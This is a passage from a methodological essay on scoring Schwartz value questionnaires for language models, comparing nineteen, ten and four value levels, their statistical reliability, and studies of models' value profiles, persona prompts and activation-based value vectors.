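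|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Two | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Three | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Four | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Five | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Coarse scoring is more sensitive when at least two of the five values rise by similar amounts. If only one rises, refined scoring can detect a change about half as large as coarse scoring can. If two values move in opposite directions, as in the conformity example, the average may show no change. In that example, with a standard error of 0.15, one kind of conformity would have a *z* of 4 and the other −4, both well past the threshold for nineteen tests.

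The five refined scores can also be tested jointly by adding up their squared *z* values. This test can detect changes in any direction, including opposite ones, but it is less sensitive than the average to a shared change because it ignores whether the values moved the same way. In the example of five equal rises, it gives a probability of about 11%.

The advantage of averaging depends heavily on independent errors. If the errors of any two of the five values correlate at *r*, the standard error of their mean is

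0.15 × √[(1 + 4*r*)/5]

If the errors correlate at *r* = 0.3, *z* drops from 2.98 to 2.01. A correlation of 0.11 is enough to bring it below the four-test threshold of 2.50. Correlated errors are likely when a model writes all 57 ratings in one reply, because earlier ratings can influence later ones.

Noise is also a weaker reason for coarse scoring in models than in people, because few people would fill in the same questionnaire sixty times, as a model can. With sixty runs per version instead of ten, the standard error of each refined score falls to 0.061, and a rise of 0.20 passes even the threshold for nineteen tests. More runs do not fix problems with the items, since a model that misreads one of the three portraits for a value may misread it in every run.

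### Unequal weights

As the conservation example showed, a higher-order value's score depends on whether a researcher averages its refined values or its basic values. The table gives each basic value's share of the score under both methods. It leaves out face and humility and counts hedonism as openness to change.

| Higher-order value | Basic value | Share when averaging refined values | Share when averaging basic values |
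|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Openness to change | Hedonism | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Self-enhancement | Power | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Conservation | Security | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Conservation | Conformity | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Conservation | Tradition | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | 2/5 | 1/2 |
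| Self-transcendence | Universalism | 3/5 | 1/2 |

Both approaches are in use. Corbelli's function averages the basic values, while *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* groups the five refined values directly under self-transcendence.

The choice of average can reverse the direction of a measured change. Suppose a new version of a model scores 0.9 on universalism, down from 1.2, and 0.6 on benevolence, up from 0.2. Self-transcendence falls from 0.80 to 0.78 if it is calculated as the mean of five refined values, but rises from 0.70 to 0.75 if it is calculated as the mean of two basic values. Researchers using different averages could therefore disagree about whether the new version expresses slightly more or slightly less concern for others.

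This reversal occurs only when the two basic values move in opposite directions and benevolence changes by between 1 and 1.5 times as much as universalism (1.33 times in the example). Within that range, neither version of the self-transcendence score can move by more than a quarter of the change in universalism, so a researcher who requires a change to exceed noise will often dismiss both results. The two opposite movements of 0.3 and 0.4 are the finding worth reporting, and they are already visible with ten values.

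### Rank correlations with four, ten and nineteen values

Ipsative stability is a correlation across values, so with four values it is calculated from only four data points. Four values can be ranked in 24 orders. If two profiles' rankings were unrelated, they would match exactly one time in 24, or 4.2%, and be exact opposites equally often. A two-sided test counts both extremes, so even a perfect match has a p-value of 8.3% and fails to reach the usual 5% level.

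To be significant at 5% in a two-sided test, a Spearman correlation has to reach 0.648 with ten values and 0.460 with nineteen, according to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* (0.025 column, since the table is one-sided). Published thresholds vary a little. Ramsey (1989), in *Critical Values for Spearman’s Rank Order Correlation*, noted errors in textbook tables and computed exact values for up to 18 entries and close approximations from 19 upwards.

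The same event also produces very different correlations at the three levels:

| | Four values | Ten values | Nineteen values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring values trade places | 0.80 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| The highest and lowest values trade places | −0.80 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Needed for two-sided *p* below 0.05 | Not possible | 0.648 | 0.460 |

A correlation of 0.80 between two four-value profiles means that two adjacent values have swapped ranks, perhaps because of a tiny difference in scores. The same correlation between two nineteen-value profiles means much more reordering. A nineteen-value profile in which the most and least important values have swapped places still correlates at 0.43 with the original. Ipsative stability figures from studies that scored different numbers of values are therefore not comparable.

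The lower threshold for nineteen values is also justified only if they are nineteen separate pieces of information. If a researcher entered each of ten scores twice in two profiles, a correlation of 0.55 between the profiles would not change, but the threshold would fall from 0.648 to 0.447. The result would become significant although the researcher had measured nothing new. Splitting benevolence into caring and dependability has much the same effect if a model always gives the two nearly the same ratings.

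Passing the threshold is weak evidence of stability, because the test only rules out that the two orders are unrelated. A model's priorities could change a lot and still correlate with the old ones. To detect drift, a researcher can compare the correlation between occasions with the correlation between repeated runs on one occasion. If repeated runs correlate at 0.95 and the two occasions at 0.75, something beyond chance variation has probably changed, even though 0.75 is significant for ten values. This comparison also works for four values if there are enough runs to average.

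Rank-order stability avoids this problem because its precision depends on the number of respondents. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* scored only the four higher-order values, but its first correlation for openness to change (0.55) is based on 194 people. Kovač and colleagues had models play 60 fictional characters, and the threshold for a group of that size is 0.255 whether four, ten or nineteen values are scored.

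Ranks also don't show the size of a change. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by measuring the distance between two profiles as the sum of squared differences between their scores. Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 88 measures of profile similarity in *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* and kept 43 after removing duplicates and unsuitable ones. Reporting a distance as well as a rank correlation lets a researcher tell a near-tie that flipped from a real reversal.

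### An order that nearly everyone shares

Most people rate benevolence high and power low. Two strangers' profiles will therefore correlate, and so will one person's profiles from different years, even if everything distinctive about that person has changed. *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, a review of research on personality profiles, calls the shared part of a profile normative and the individual's deviations from it distinctive.

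In symbols, a respondent's score on value *k* is the group's average for that value plus a personal deviation. Suppose the deviations are unrelated to the group's averages, which stay the same. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation between a respondent's two profiles is then

*I* = (*S* + *r* × *D*) / (*S* + *D*)

Here *S* is the variance of the group's averages across the values, *D* is the variance of the respondent's deviations from those averages, and *r* is the correlation between the deviations on the two occasions. If *S* is three quarters of the total variance and the deviations on the two occasions are unrelated (*r* = 0), the correlation between the two full profiles is 0.75. If the deviations correlate at *r* = 0.5, the correlation between the profiles is 0.875.

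Studies of people show similar effects. In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, people's rankings of what they wanted in a partner correlated at 0.73 over 13 years, but at 0.53 after the researchers removed the average profile. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compared self-ratings with another person's ratings in 4,115 pairs. The average correlation was 0.57 with raw scores and 0.41 after standardizing each trait to remove the shared profile. But standardizing raised the correlation for between 15% and 22% of pairs in the four countries studied.

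The shared order raises correlations between respondents most at the four-value level. Suppose all respondents agree on which value comes first and which comes last, and order the rest at random. Two unrelated respondents will then correlate at 0.90 on average with four values, 0.49 with ten and 0.28 with nineteen. An ipsative stability of 0.90 would be impressive for a nineteen-value profile, but with four values it could be no higher than the correlation between two unrelated respondents.

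For this reason, ipsative and rank-order stability can take opposite extreme values. For example, three characters might all put benevolence first, then self-direction, conformity and power, with the second character's score between the other two characters' scores on every value. If the first and third characters exchange all their scores in a new conversation, each character still has the same order of values, so ipsative stability is 1. But the order of the characters has reversed on every value, so rank-order stability is −1.

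Kovač and colleagues found a milder version of this in Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. As conversations grew longer, the characters it played moved towards the profile the model gives when playing no character. Their ipsative stability stayed high while their rank-order stability fell. A researcher who measured only ipsative stability would have missed that the characters were becoming more alike.

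To remove the order of values that respondents share, a researcher has to subtract from each value's score the average for that value across respondents. Centring each respondent's ratings leaves the shared order in place, because it subtracts the same number from all of that respondent's scores. For a single model, the other respondents can be other models tested in the same way. If a model's profile correlates at 0.90 with its own earlier profile and at 0.88 with a competitor's, its order of values has changed little, but the researcher would have found almost the same correlation after swapping one model for the other.

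### How centring spreads a change

Centring affects mean-level change and rank-order stability but not ipsative stability. In the earlier tradition example, it lowered every other score by about 0.05, but the effect grows with the number of items whose ratings change. If a model rates all fifteen self-transcendence items one point higher, its overall average rises by 15/57, or 0.26. Its centred self-transcendence score then rises by 0.74, and its centred scores for all other values fall by 0.26.

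With the standard error of 0.067 from the earlier example, a fall of 0.26 in conservation would have a *z* of about −3.9. The researcher would report a significant decline in conservation even though none of the model's conservation ratings had changed. The subtraction alone would also lower self-enhancement by the same amount, which would look like the conflict between self-transcendence and self-enhancement that Schwartz's theory predicts.

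Profiles with fewer scores have more of this built-in opposition. If *K* scores vary equally and always add up to zero, the average correlation between two of them is −1/(*K* − 1). That is −0.06 for nineteen values, −0.11 for ten and −0.33 for four. A moderate negative correlation between two higher-order values is therefore poor evidence that a model treats them as opposites.

Centred scores also don't show which values' ratings changed. In the noise example, five refined values rise by 0.20, so the centred scores of the other fourteen must fall by 0.07 on average. The model could have produced this result by changing only the five, raising their ratings by 0.27, or by changing only the other fourteen, lowering theirs by 0.27. Raw scores distinguish these two cases, but only if the model used the rating scale in the same way both times.

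Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that the average that centring removes can be meaningful, because someone who rates every value highly may be more guided by values in general. In their five samples, respondents' average ratings correlated at 0.978 or higher with the first principal component of the ten values, the dimension that captures the most variation between respondents. This component accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance, so centring discards a good deal of information.

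A language model's higher average could reflect a greater tendency to agree with whatever a portrait describes. A researcher could check this by adding portraits that have nothing to do with values, such as a person who prefers tea to coffee. If their ratings also rise, the model is probably using the scale differently, and centring is the right correction.

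## Whether nineteen values can be told apart, in people and in models

Scoring nineteen values instead of ten makes sense only if respondents distinguish between them. If everyone rates the two kinds of conformity alike, splitting conformity only adds noise. Psychologists have tested the nineteen values on tens of thousands of people and found support for most of the distinctions. But their tests compare many respondents with one another, and a language model is only one respondent.

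### Three statistical tests

Cronbach's alpha measures whether the items for a value agree, in the sense that people who rate one of them highly tend to rate the others highly too. For *k* items,

α = [*k*/(*k* − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the items' variances)/(variance of their total)]

Alpha is 1 if the items agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. It also rises with the number of items. If the items vary equally and correlate at *r* on average, the formula becomes

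α = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If the average correlation between items is *r* = 0.23, a three-item scale has a poor alpha of 0.47, while an eighteen-item scale has a good alpha of 0.84. A high alpha for a broad value therefore doesn't show that its items measure a single thing.

Confirmatory factor analysis tests this more directly. The researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which value. The analysis treats each rating as a contribution from the item's value plus an error, and estimates the contributions that best reproduce the correlations among all the items. Fit indices measure how well they do so. Researchers usually accept a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect, and a common upper limit for RMSEA is 0.08, where 0 is perfect. If two supposed values are really one, the analysis will find a correlation close to 1 between them.

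Multidimensional scaling maps items or values so that highly correlated ones lie close together. Researchers check whether each value's items occupy a separate region and whether the regions form the predicted circle.

### The nineteen values in people

For the 2012 revision, Schwartz and colleagues gave a forerunner of the PVQ-RR to 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. Nine samples used a 6-point scale and six used an 11-point scale. The factor analysis assumed nineteen values plus a tendency to rate everything highly. At first it fitted too poorly, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.869 in the 6-point samples. They then dropped nine of the 57 items and moved one, about loyalty, from dependability to caring, which raised the CFI to 0.915. In the 11-point samples, where 13% of the answers were missing, it reached only 0.892. No two of the nineteen values correlated above 0.80.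 Grouping them into the original ten lowered the CFI slightly, to 0.886 in the 6-point samples and 0.860 in the 11-point samples.

These figures are somewhat inflated, because the team used the same answers to decide which items to drop. The maps also left room for judgement. Schwartz and colleagues could bend the line they drew around a value's items, and they counted a three-item value as separate if the line enclosed no more than one item from another value. By that standard, at least 17 of the 19 values were separate in 80% of the samples. Humility and interpersonal conformity shared a region on the combined map for the 6-point samples. Benevolence and universalism had traded places on the circle, which put benevolence next to self-direction.

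Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the finished PVQ-RR on new data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. The average alpha was 0.70 for the nineteen values, 0.76 for the ten and 0.84 for the four. All four higher-order values passed 0.70 in every group. Fifteen of the nineteen values passed 0.60 in at least 41 groups, and the remaining four were weaker. The values in the last column of the table were calculated from the average alphas using the short formula above.

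| Refined value | Average alpha | Groups above 0.60 (of 49) | Implied correlation between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction of thought | 0.65 | 35 | 0.38 |
| Achievement | 0.60 | 27 | 0.33 |
| Personal security | 0.58 | 16 | 0.32 |
| Humility | 0.47 | 4 | 0.23 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that humility may be hard to measure reliably with any set of items, because it combines self-restraint with concern for others. The higher-order values have much higher reliability, but partly because they have more items. In this study, conservation and self-transcendence had eighteen items each, and an alpha of 0.84 on eighteen items requires an average correlation between items of only 0.23, the same as the average for humility's items.

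The factor analyses examined each higher-order group of values separately because their purpose was to distinguish neighbouring values. The six values in self-transcendence, including humility, could be distinguished in nearly every cultural group, and those in conservation and openness to change in more than 80%. But the model for self-enhancement, which comprises achievement, dominance and resources, met the RMSEA standard in only 22 of the 49 cultural groups, though small adjustments for similarly worded items made the fit acceptable in all of them. The CFI for self-enhancement tended to be higher in more developed societies (*r* = 0.55). Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people who live with scarcity have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest.

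On the map of all 49 groups combined, the nineteen values appeared in the predicted order, which by then placed benevolence next to self-direction, as the 2012 data had. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, also found support for nineteen values and four higher-order values among 9,590 Chinese respondents.

These results are about whole populations. Telling two related values apart in one respondent is harder, because the difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If two scores vary equally, have the same alpha and correlate at *r*, the reliability of their difference is

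(α − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

If two scales each have an alpha of 0.70 and correlate at 0.50, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only 0.40. A person's scores on the two kinds of conformity can therefore each be reasonably reliable while the difference between them is mostly measurement error.

### Shorter questionnaires

How many values researchers can separate also depends on the items. Cieciuch and Schwartz (2012), in *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40*, separated fifteen values in the answers of 10,439 people in Poland. These fifteen are not a subset of the later nineteen, because achievement split into ambition and showing success, while power, conformity and benevolence stayed whole. The PVQ-RR treats achievement as one value, but its three achievement items show traces of the same split. In 13 of the 49 groups, the items about having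 ambitions and being successful were more closely related to each other than the factor analysis allowed. The third item is about recognition.

The PVQ-21 supports fewer than ten values. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, report that studies of the European Social Survey could identify only seven, after merging some neighbouring pairs. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* scored nine values by merging tradition with conformity, and the merged value had the lowest alpha, 0.60.

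Schwartz and Cieciuch give average alphas for the ten values on each instrument: 0.76 for the PVQ-RR, 0.64 for the PVQ-40, 0.61 for the Schwartz Value Survey and 0.57 for the PVQ-21. The PVQ-21's figure is low largely because its scales are short, since two items that correlate at 0.40 have an alpha of 0.57. Longer scales would raise alpha, but they would not necessarily separate the merged pairs. Researchers who score a model's PVQ-21 answers as ten values, as Song and colleagues did, are already drawing finer distinctions than the human data support. A single PVQ-21 item might still express one refined value well, but researchers cannot calculate alpha from one item or separate the value from that item's wording.

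### Whether finer scores predict more

Even if two values are statistically distinct, the distinction is useful only if they relate differently to something else, as the two kinds of conformity do. In the 2012 data, conformity to rules correlated at 0.20 with the view that it is terribly wrong to lie to someone to avoid making them angry, while interpersonal conformity correlated with it at 0.02.

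Parts of the same broad value can even correlate with age in opposite directions. In an Italian sample, older people cared more about two parts of universalism, nature (*r* = 0.26) and the welfare of all people (0.17), but less about a third, tolerance (−0.13). In an earlier Italian study that measured only universalism as a whole, the correlation with age was 0.09, which hid the negative correlation for tolerance.

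Schwartz and colleagues also compared how well ten and nineteen values predicted two opinions. The ten-value scores explained 14.3% of the differences in whether people thought it hard to get ahead without lots of money, and the nineteen-value scores explained 16.5%. For equal rights for homosexual couples, the figures were 13.0% and 15.3%. Both gains are modest, at just over two percentage points. For the question about money, six values contributed in both analyses, so the gain didn't come from using more predictors. The nineteen-value analysis picked out the relevant part of each broad value, such as the resources part of power.

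Those results concern opinions, and there is less evidence on behaviour. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) compared three value questionnaires as predictors among British psychology students. The PVQ-RR best predicted prosocial behaviour, mental health and pro-environmental behaviour. But the other two questionnaires came from different theories, so the result doesn't show whether nineteen scores predict behaviour better than ten scores from the same answers.

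### Language models and the human circle

Rozen and colleagues made the fullest comparison of models with the human structure. They compared six models' PVQ-RR answers, under the basic prompt and the four kinds of persona, with the data from the 49 cultural groups.

For many combinations of model and prompt, the order of the nineteen values by average priority correlated with the human order at more than 0.8. The correlation was very low for GPT-4 with the basic prompt. Models playing personas generally put benevolence near the top and power at the bottom, as people do.

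The second comparison concerned the circle of values. Rozen and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of values across the 300 runs for each prompt and temperature, then used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a map. They rotated and shifted this map to match the human one as closely as possible and added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. A total of 0 would mean the maps were identical.

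| Prompt | Smallest distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Name | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Demographic description | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Generated biography | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10 | 0.23 |

With the basic prompt, every model was far from the human circle. The distances were also erratic. For Gemma 2 9B, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 almost doubled the distance, from 0.42 to 0.82. For Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0, some values did not vary between runs, which made a map impossible. With value anchors, all six models came close to the circle at both temperatures. It is hard to judge how close, because the results table doesn't show how far a single human group lies from the benchmark.

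### How value anchoring produces the circle

Rozen and colleagues took their value anchors from a different questionnaire so that the prompts would not repeat PVQ-RR items. Each prompt names one value and gives no instruction about the other eighteen.

The models adjusted the other values anyway. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and the values on the opposite side scored lowest. When Rozen and colleagues aligned the results for all the anchors and averaged them, the scores followed a sine curve around the circle. Gemma 2 9B fitted this pattern less well than the other models.

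A curve of this shape is enough to produce the circle. Suppose the values sit at equal steps around it, with value *k* at angle *θ*(*k*), and a persona anchored at angle *φ* gives value *k* the centred score

*x*(*k*) = *A* × cos[*θ*(*k*) − *φ*]

where *A* is the strength of the effect. If the researcher uses every anchor equally often, the correlation between values *j* and *k* across personas is

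cos[*θ*(*j*) − *θ*(*k*)]

Neighbouring values, 19 degrees apart, then correlate at 0.95. Values a quarter of the circle apart are uncorrelated, and those on opposite sides correlate at nearly −1. A map of these correlations is a perfect circle.

Rozen and colleagues see this as evidence that a model can play a coherent person, since it infers which values go with the one in the prompt. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the model distinguishes nineteen values. In the formula, a persona's whole profile follows from two numbers, the strength and the angle of the anchor. Real answers also deviate from the curve, and only those deviations could show that a model treats values such as caring and dependability as more than two nearby points. Rank agreement and distance from the human map don't test for this.

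### Evidence from the averages

Rozen and colleagues publish average scores, which allow a simpler check of whether a model rates the parts of a broad value differently. The table shows the scores for the two kinds of conformity when the models answered as named people at temperature 0. The human figures are medians from the 49 groups.

| Respondent | Conformity to rules | Interpersonal conformity | Average of the two |
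|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.26 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 0.48 | −0.74 | −0.13 |
| Gemini Pro | −1.18 | −0.90 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.35 | −0.89 | −0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.84 | −0.94 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.34 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

GPT-4 and both Gemma models score following rules and not upsetting people more than a point apart. Gemma 2 9B rates rules well above its average and not upsetting people well below it. A ten-value profile would combine the two as conformity and show it as near average. The gap was almost the same at temperature 0.7.

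The wording of the items may still explain the gap. One of the interpersonal items describes someone who thinks it important never to annoy anyone. A model could give this item a low rating because of the word "never", even if it placed a high value on other people's feelings. Asking about the same value in less absolute terms would show whether the wording explains the gap.

For other values, the finer scores add nothing. Under the same prompt, GPT-4 gave the same average score, 0.66, to both kinds of self-direction, both kinds of benevolence, and two of the three kinds of universalism, probably because it gave all of these items the same high rating. So even for one model and one prompt, only some of the nineteen values can be told apart.

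### What nineteen scores mean for a single model

Rozen and colleagues argue that language models cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities, because the basic prompt produced either almost no variation between runs or inconsistent answers about the same value. If they are right, a model's nineteen scores under a basic prompt are just averages of ratings, and researchers should not read them as priorities.

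We would expect little variation from a respondent with fixed priorities. The human circle describes differences between people, such as the tendency of those who care more about tradition than others do to care less about stimulation. If one person filled in the PVQ-RR 300 times in an afternoon, the answers would differ only through carelessness or changes of mood. Their correlations might not form a circle either, but nobody would conclude that the person had no values. A single model's profile does not need to reproduce differences between people, so a large distance from the circle under the basic prompt is weak evidence that the model's priorities are incoherent.

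Cronbach's alpha is of limited use when it is calculated from one model's repeated answers. If the model gives identical answers every time, the variance is zero and alpha is undefined. If the answers vary because of random sampling, alpha measures whether the fluctuations in a value's three items move together, which has little to do with whether the items measure the same value.

Inconsistent answers to items about the same value are a more serious problem, which this reply does not solve. A researcher can look for them in a single profile. Suppose a model rates the three items for one value 4, 4 and 4, and those for a closely related value 5, 5 and 5. The averages are 4 and 5, and every item supports the difference. If the ratings are instead 2, 4 and 6 for the first value and 3, 6 and 6 for the second, the averages are the same, but the ratings within each value differ by more than the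 two averages do. Readers who see only the nineteen averages cannot tell which case applies. Repeated runs may not settle whether the model distinguishes the two values, so the researcher would need new items for both.

### A shared tendency across questionnaires

Another approach is to treat each model as one respondent in a group, which restores the differences between respondents that the human methods need. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, using 50 models and 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, emotion, thinking styles and values. They sent one item at a time without saying who the respondent was. They then reduced each questionnaire to a single score and looked for patterns across the 45 scores.

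The first principal component, a weighted sum of the scores, accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models, and the second accounted for 12.0%. With 45 unrelated scores and 50 models, the largest component would account for roughly 8%. Questionnaires on subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty all had correlations above 0.9 in absolute value with the first component. Much of the apparent variety in psychological differences between models is therefore one difference measured repeatedly.

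To find out what the component measured, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 items on six properties, without seeing any model's answers. Two were independently related to the component. Models at one end tended to endorse statements about inner experience, and models at the other end socially desirable statements. Social desirability had the stronger association (−0.41, against 0.23 for inner experience, in standardized units). A second experiment supports the link to inner experience. Models disagreed less on some items when told to answer as a typical human, and a score built from those items correlated at 0.86 with the component. But the six properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component.

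This finding makes a Schwartz profile harder to interpret. Centring removes a tendency to agree with everything, but not a tendency to agree with what sounds good. A model with the second tendency would rate caring for others high and controlling others low. People rank these values in roughly the same order, so high rank agreement with people could reflect socially desirable answering as much as human-like priorities. A model that avoids claiming experiences might also rate hedonism low whatever its priorities, because the hedonism items describe enjoying oneself.

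However, the study gave each questionnaire only one score, so its main analysis did not use differences between values within a questionnaire and does not show that the nineteen values collapse into one. A more direct test would be to give the PVQ-RR alone to the same 50 models and run the human factor analysis on the results, but 50 respondents are too few to estimate nineteen factors well. Analyzing one higher-order group of values at a time, as in the 49-group study, might work.

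### Value directions inside models

Questionnaires record only a model's answers, but *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines activations, the lists of numbers a model computes while processing text. For each of the ten basic values, GPT-4o wrote pairs of passages with matching settings and sentence structures, one expressing the value and the other its opposite. Jin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on another model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of passage. The "value vector" is the direction in those activations that best separates the two kinds.

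Adding these vectors to the activations of Llama 2 7B changed its answers. Three human judges found that 79% to 87% of the steered answers favoured the intended value, compared with 30% to 43% of the answers the model gave when a prompt asked it to play someone with that value.

Jin and colleagues then compared the ten directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Values in the same higher-order group tended to have similar directions, as Schwartz's theory predicts. But some values that the theory treats as opposed, notably security and self-direction, also had similar directions. They conclude that the model does not replicate the human value system and that it represents some values in ways that conflict with people's understanding of them.

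The method could also produce that similarity. The passages for security and self-direction might both describe people who plan carefully, and the classifier would then detect the planning. Jin and colleagues found a related fault in their first set of passages, where "security" often meant digital or financial security, and they introduced the matched pairs to correct it. The correction may be incomplete, because when they translated the security vector back into words in a newer model, Llama 3 8B, the closest words included "Installing" and "diligence".

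A value vector also represents how a model encodes an idea, not how much the model prioritizes it. A historian can understand feudal loyalty precisely without caring about it. The vectors therefore can't confirm or refute a questionnaire profile, but they could help show whether a model distinguishes the refined values. Jin and colleagues used only ten values, but a researcher could train two vectors for conformity to rules and two for interpersonal conformity, using different passages for each vector. If vectors for different kinds of conformity differ in direction no more than vectors for the same kind, this method provides no evidence that the model separates the two kinds.

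## Value profiles of language models at different levels

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten times each in August 2023. They tested the same chatbots again in November, twenty times each, for a second article, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*. Both times they scored the answers as nineteen, ten and four values, so these studies come closest to a direct comparison of the three levels, but each published analysis uses only one level.

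### Two profiles of the same four chatbots

In the August prompt, each model was told that its creators had designed it to have "a certain personality style" and was asked how well each portrait matched the style they wanted. The ratings are therefore each model's account of its developer's intentions. A slightly reworded prompt gave similar results.

For the ten basic values, Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.74 (tradition) to 0.97 (stimulation) in August and from 0.80 to 0.98 in November. These figures pool the answers of all four models, so they mainly show that the models differ from one another in similar ways across the items for a value. If one model rates every power item lower than another does, alpha for power rises, even if each model's own answers vary at random from run to run. Still, many researchers skip reliability checks. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed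 fourteen instruments for measuring the values or cultural leanings of language models and found replication statistics for only three.

The factor analyses and the correlations between values also use ten values. The discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that best separate the four models, apparently does too, because its test has 30 degrees of freedom, the right number for ten scores and four groups (10 × 3). Differences between models accounted for 92% of the variation in the best weighted sum in August and 95% in November, so each model had a recognizable profile. The comparison with people uses nineteen values, and neither main article reports a result for the four higher-order values.

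The ten-value score for tradition presumably includes the three humility items, which the team's table lists under tradition. A factor analysis of only three items has no degrees of freedom left to test its fit, as the team reports for achievement, hedonism and stimulation. Tradition also has three items of its own, but its August factor model had eight degrees of freedom, so the score must include other items. A language model can therefore get a higher tradition score in these studies by rating modesty highly.

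The team compared each model's average on each of the nineteen values with the median of the 49 cultural groups. In August, all four models scored above the median on universalism and below it on achievement, face and power. All except GPT-3.5 scored above it on self-direction. Three of the four scored below it on security, and the exception was GPT-3.5, on societal security. In the abstract, the team nonetheless lists security among the values that all the models de-emphasized.

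Scoring ten values could have hidden the exception too. The basic security score averages the personal and societal scores, so if GPT-3.5 scored far enough below people on personal security, its basic security score would also be below theirs. The result for face has no counterpart among the ten values.

The models differed on benevolence and conformity, but the text of the August article doesn't separate the parts of either value. Its heat map shows *t* values, which divide each difference from the human median by its standard error. A *t* value depends on how much a model's answers vary between runs as well as on the size of the difference, so readers can't average these values into ten-value results. A dark cell can mark a small difference that a model repeats very consistently. If a score has a standard deviation of 0.1 over ten runs, a difference of only 0.08 passes the August threshold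 of 2.53. With twenty runs and the November threshold of 2.14, a difference of 0.05 is enough.

In November, all four models again scored above people on universalism. Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4 scored above people on self-direction and below them on power and tradition. GPT-3.5 scored below people on self-direction and above them on power and tradition. Its result on power was the reverse of its August result, although both articles list the same August 3 version of OpenAI's models. The text of the November article doesn't quote its prompt, so a change in wording might explain the reversal.

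The team interprets the profiles as Western and liberal. That is plausible, but the benchmark was the median of all 49 groups. A profile can differ from that median in a Western direction and still be far from the profile of any Western country, so comparing the profiles directly with those of the Western groups would be a better test.

### Choices in medical dilemmas

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also tested whether the profiles predict choices. In August they wrote two mental health dilemmas, one setting universalism against power and the other self-direction against tradition. Every model chose universalism in the first and self-direction in the second in all ten runs (80 of 80 choices).

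The models never disagreed on the dilemmas, so the perfect predictions don't show that differences between their profiles predict different choices. The dilemmas also can't show which level of scoring works best, because profiles with four, ten or nineteen values would probably all have led to the same predictions. A choice between universalism and power is also a choice between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, and a choice between self-direction and tradition is also a choice between openness to change and conservation. A dilemma between following a rule and sparing someone's feelings would need the nineteen refined values.

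The November study used four dilemmas from primary care, and one of them, about flu vaccines, divided the models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 always chose the universalism option and Bard chose it in nine of ten answers, but GPT-3.5 chose the power option in nine of ten, which fits its unusually high power score. In the other dilemma about universalism and power, concerning experimental treatment abroad, only two of the 40 answers favoured power, so GPT-3.5 must have chosen universalism at least eight times. In both dilemmas about self-direction and tradition, GPT-3.5 chose self-direction every time, although it had scored above people on tradition and below them on self-direction.

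These choices are consistent with the profile. The human median for tradition is −0.72, so a model can exceed it and still rate tradition well below its own average. Predicting a choice between two values requires knowing which one the model itself ranks higher, and a comparison with people doesn't show this.

### Whether grouped values go together

A single conservation score makes most sense if respondents who care more about security also care more about conformity and tradition. The ten-value correlations published by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues can be used to check each higher-order value this way. The table includes hedonism in openness to change.

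| Higher-order value | Pair of basic values | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Security and conformity | −0.46 | −0.44 |
| Conservation | Security and tradition | −0.41 | −0.06 |
| Conservation | Conformity and tradition | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Openness to change | Self-direction and stimulation | −0.47 | −0.08 |
| Openness to change | Self-direction and hedonism | −0.46 | −0.31 |
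| Openness to change | Stimulation and hedonism | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement and power | −0.07 | 0.23 |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence and universalism | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Only stimulation and hedonism have a clear positive correlation in both studies. Security and conformity are negatively correlated in both, though they belong to the same higher-order value, conservation. Conformity and self-direction, which Schwartz's theory places on opposite sides of the circle, correlate positively both times (0.20 and 0.28). If these correlations are right, a conservation score for these models averages values that tend to move in opposite directions.

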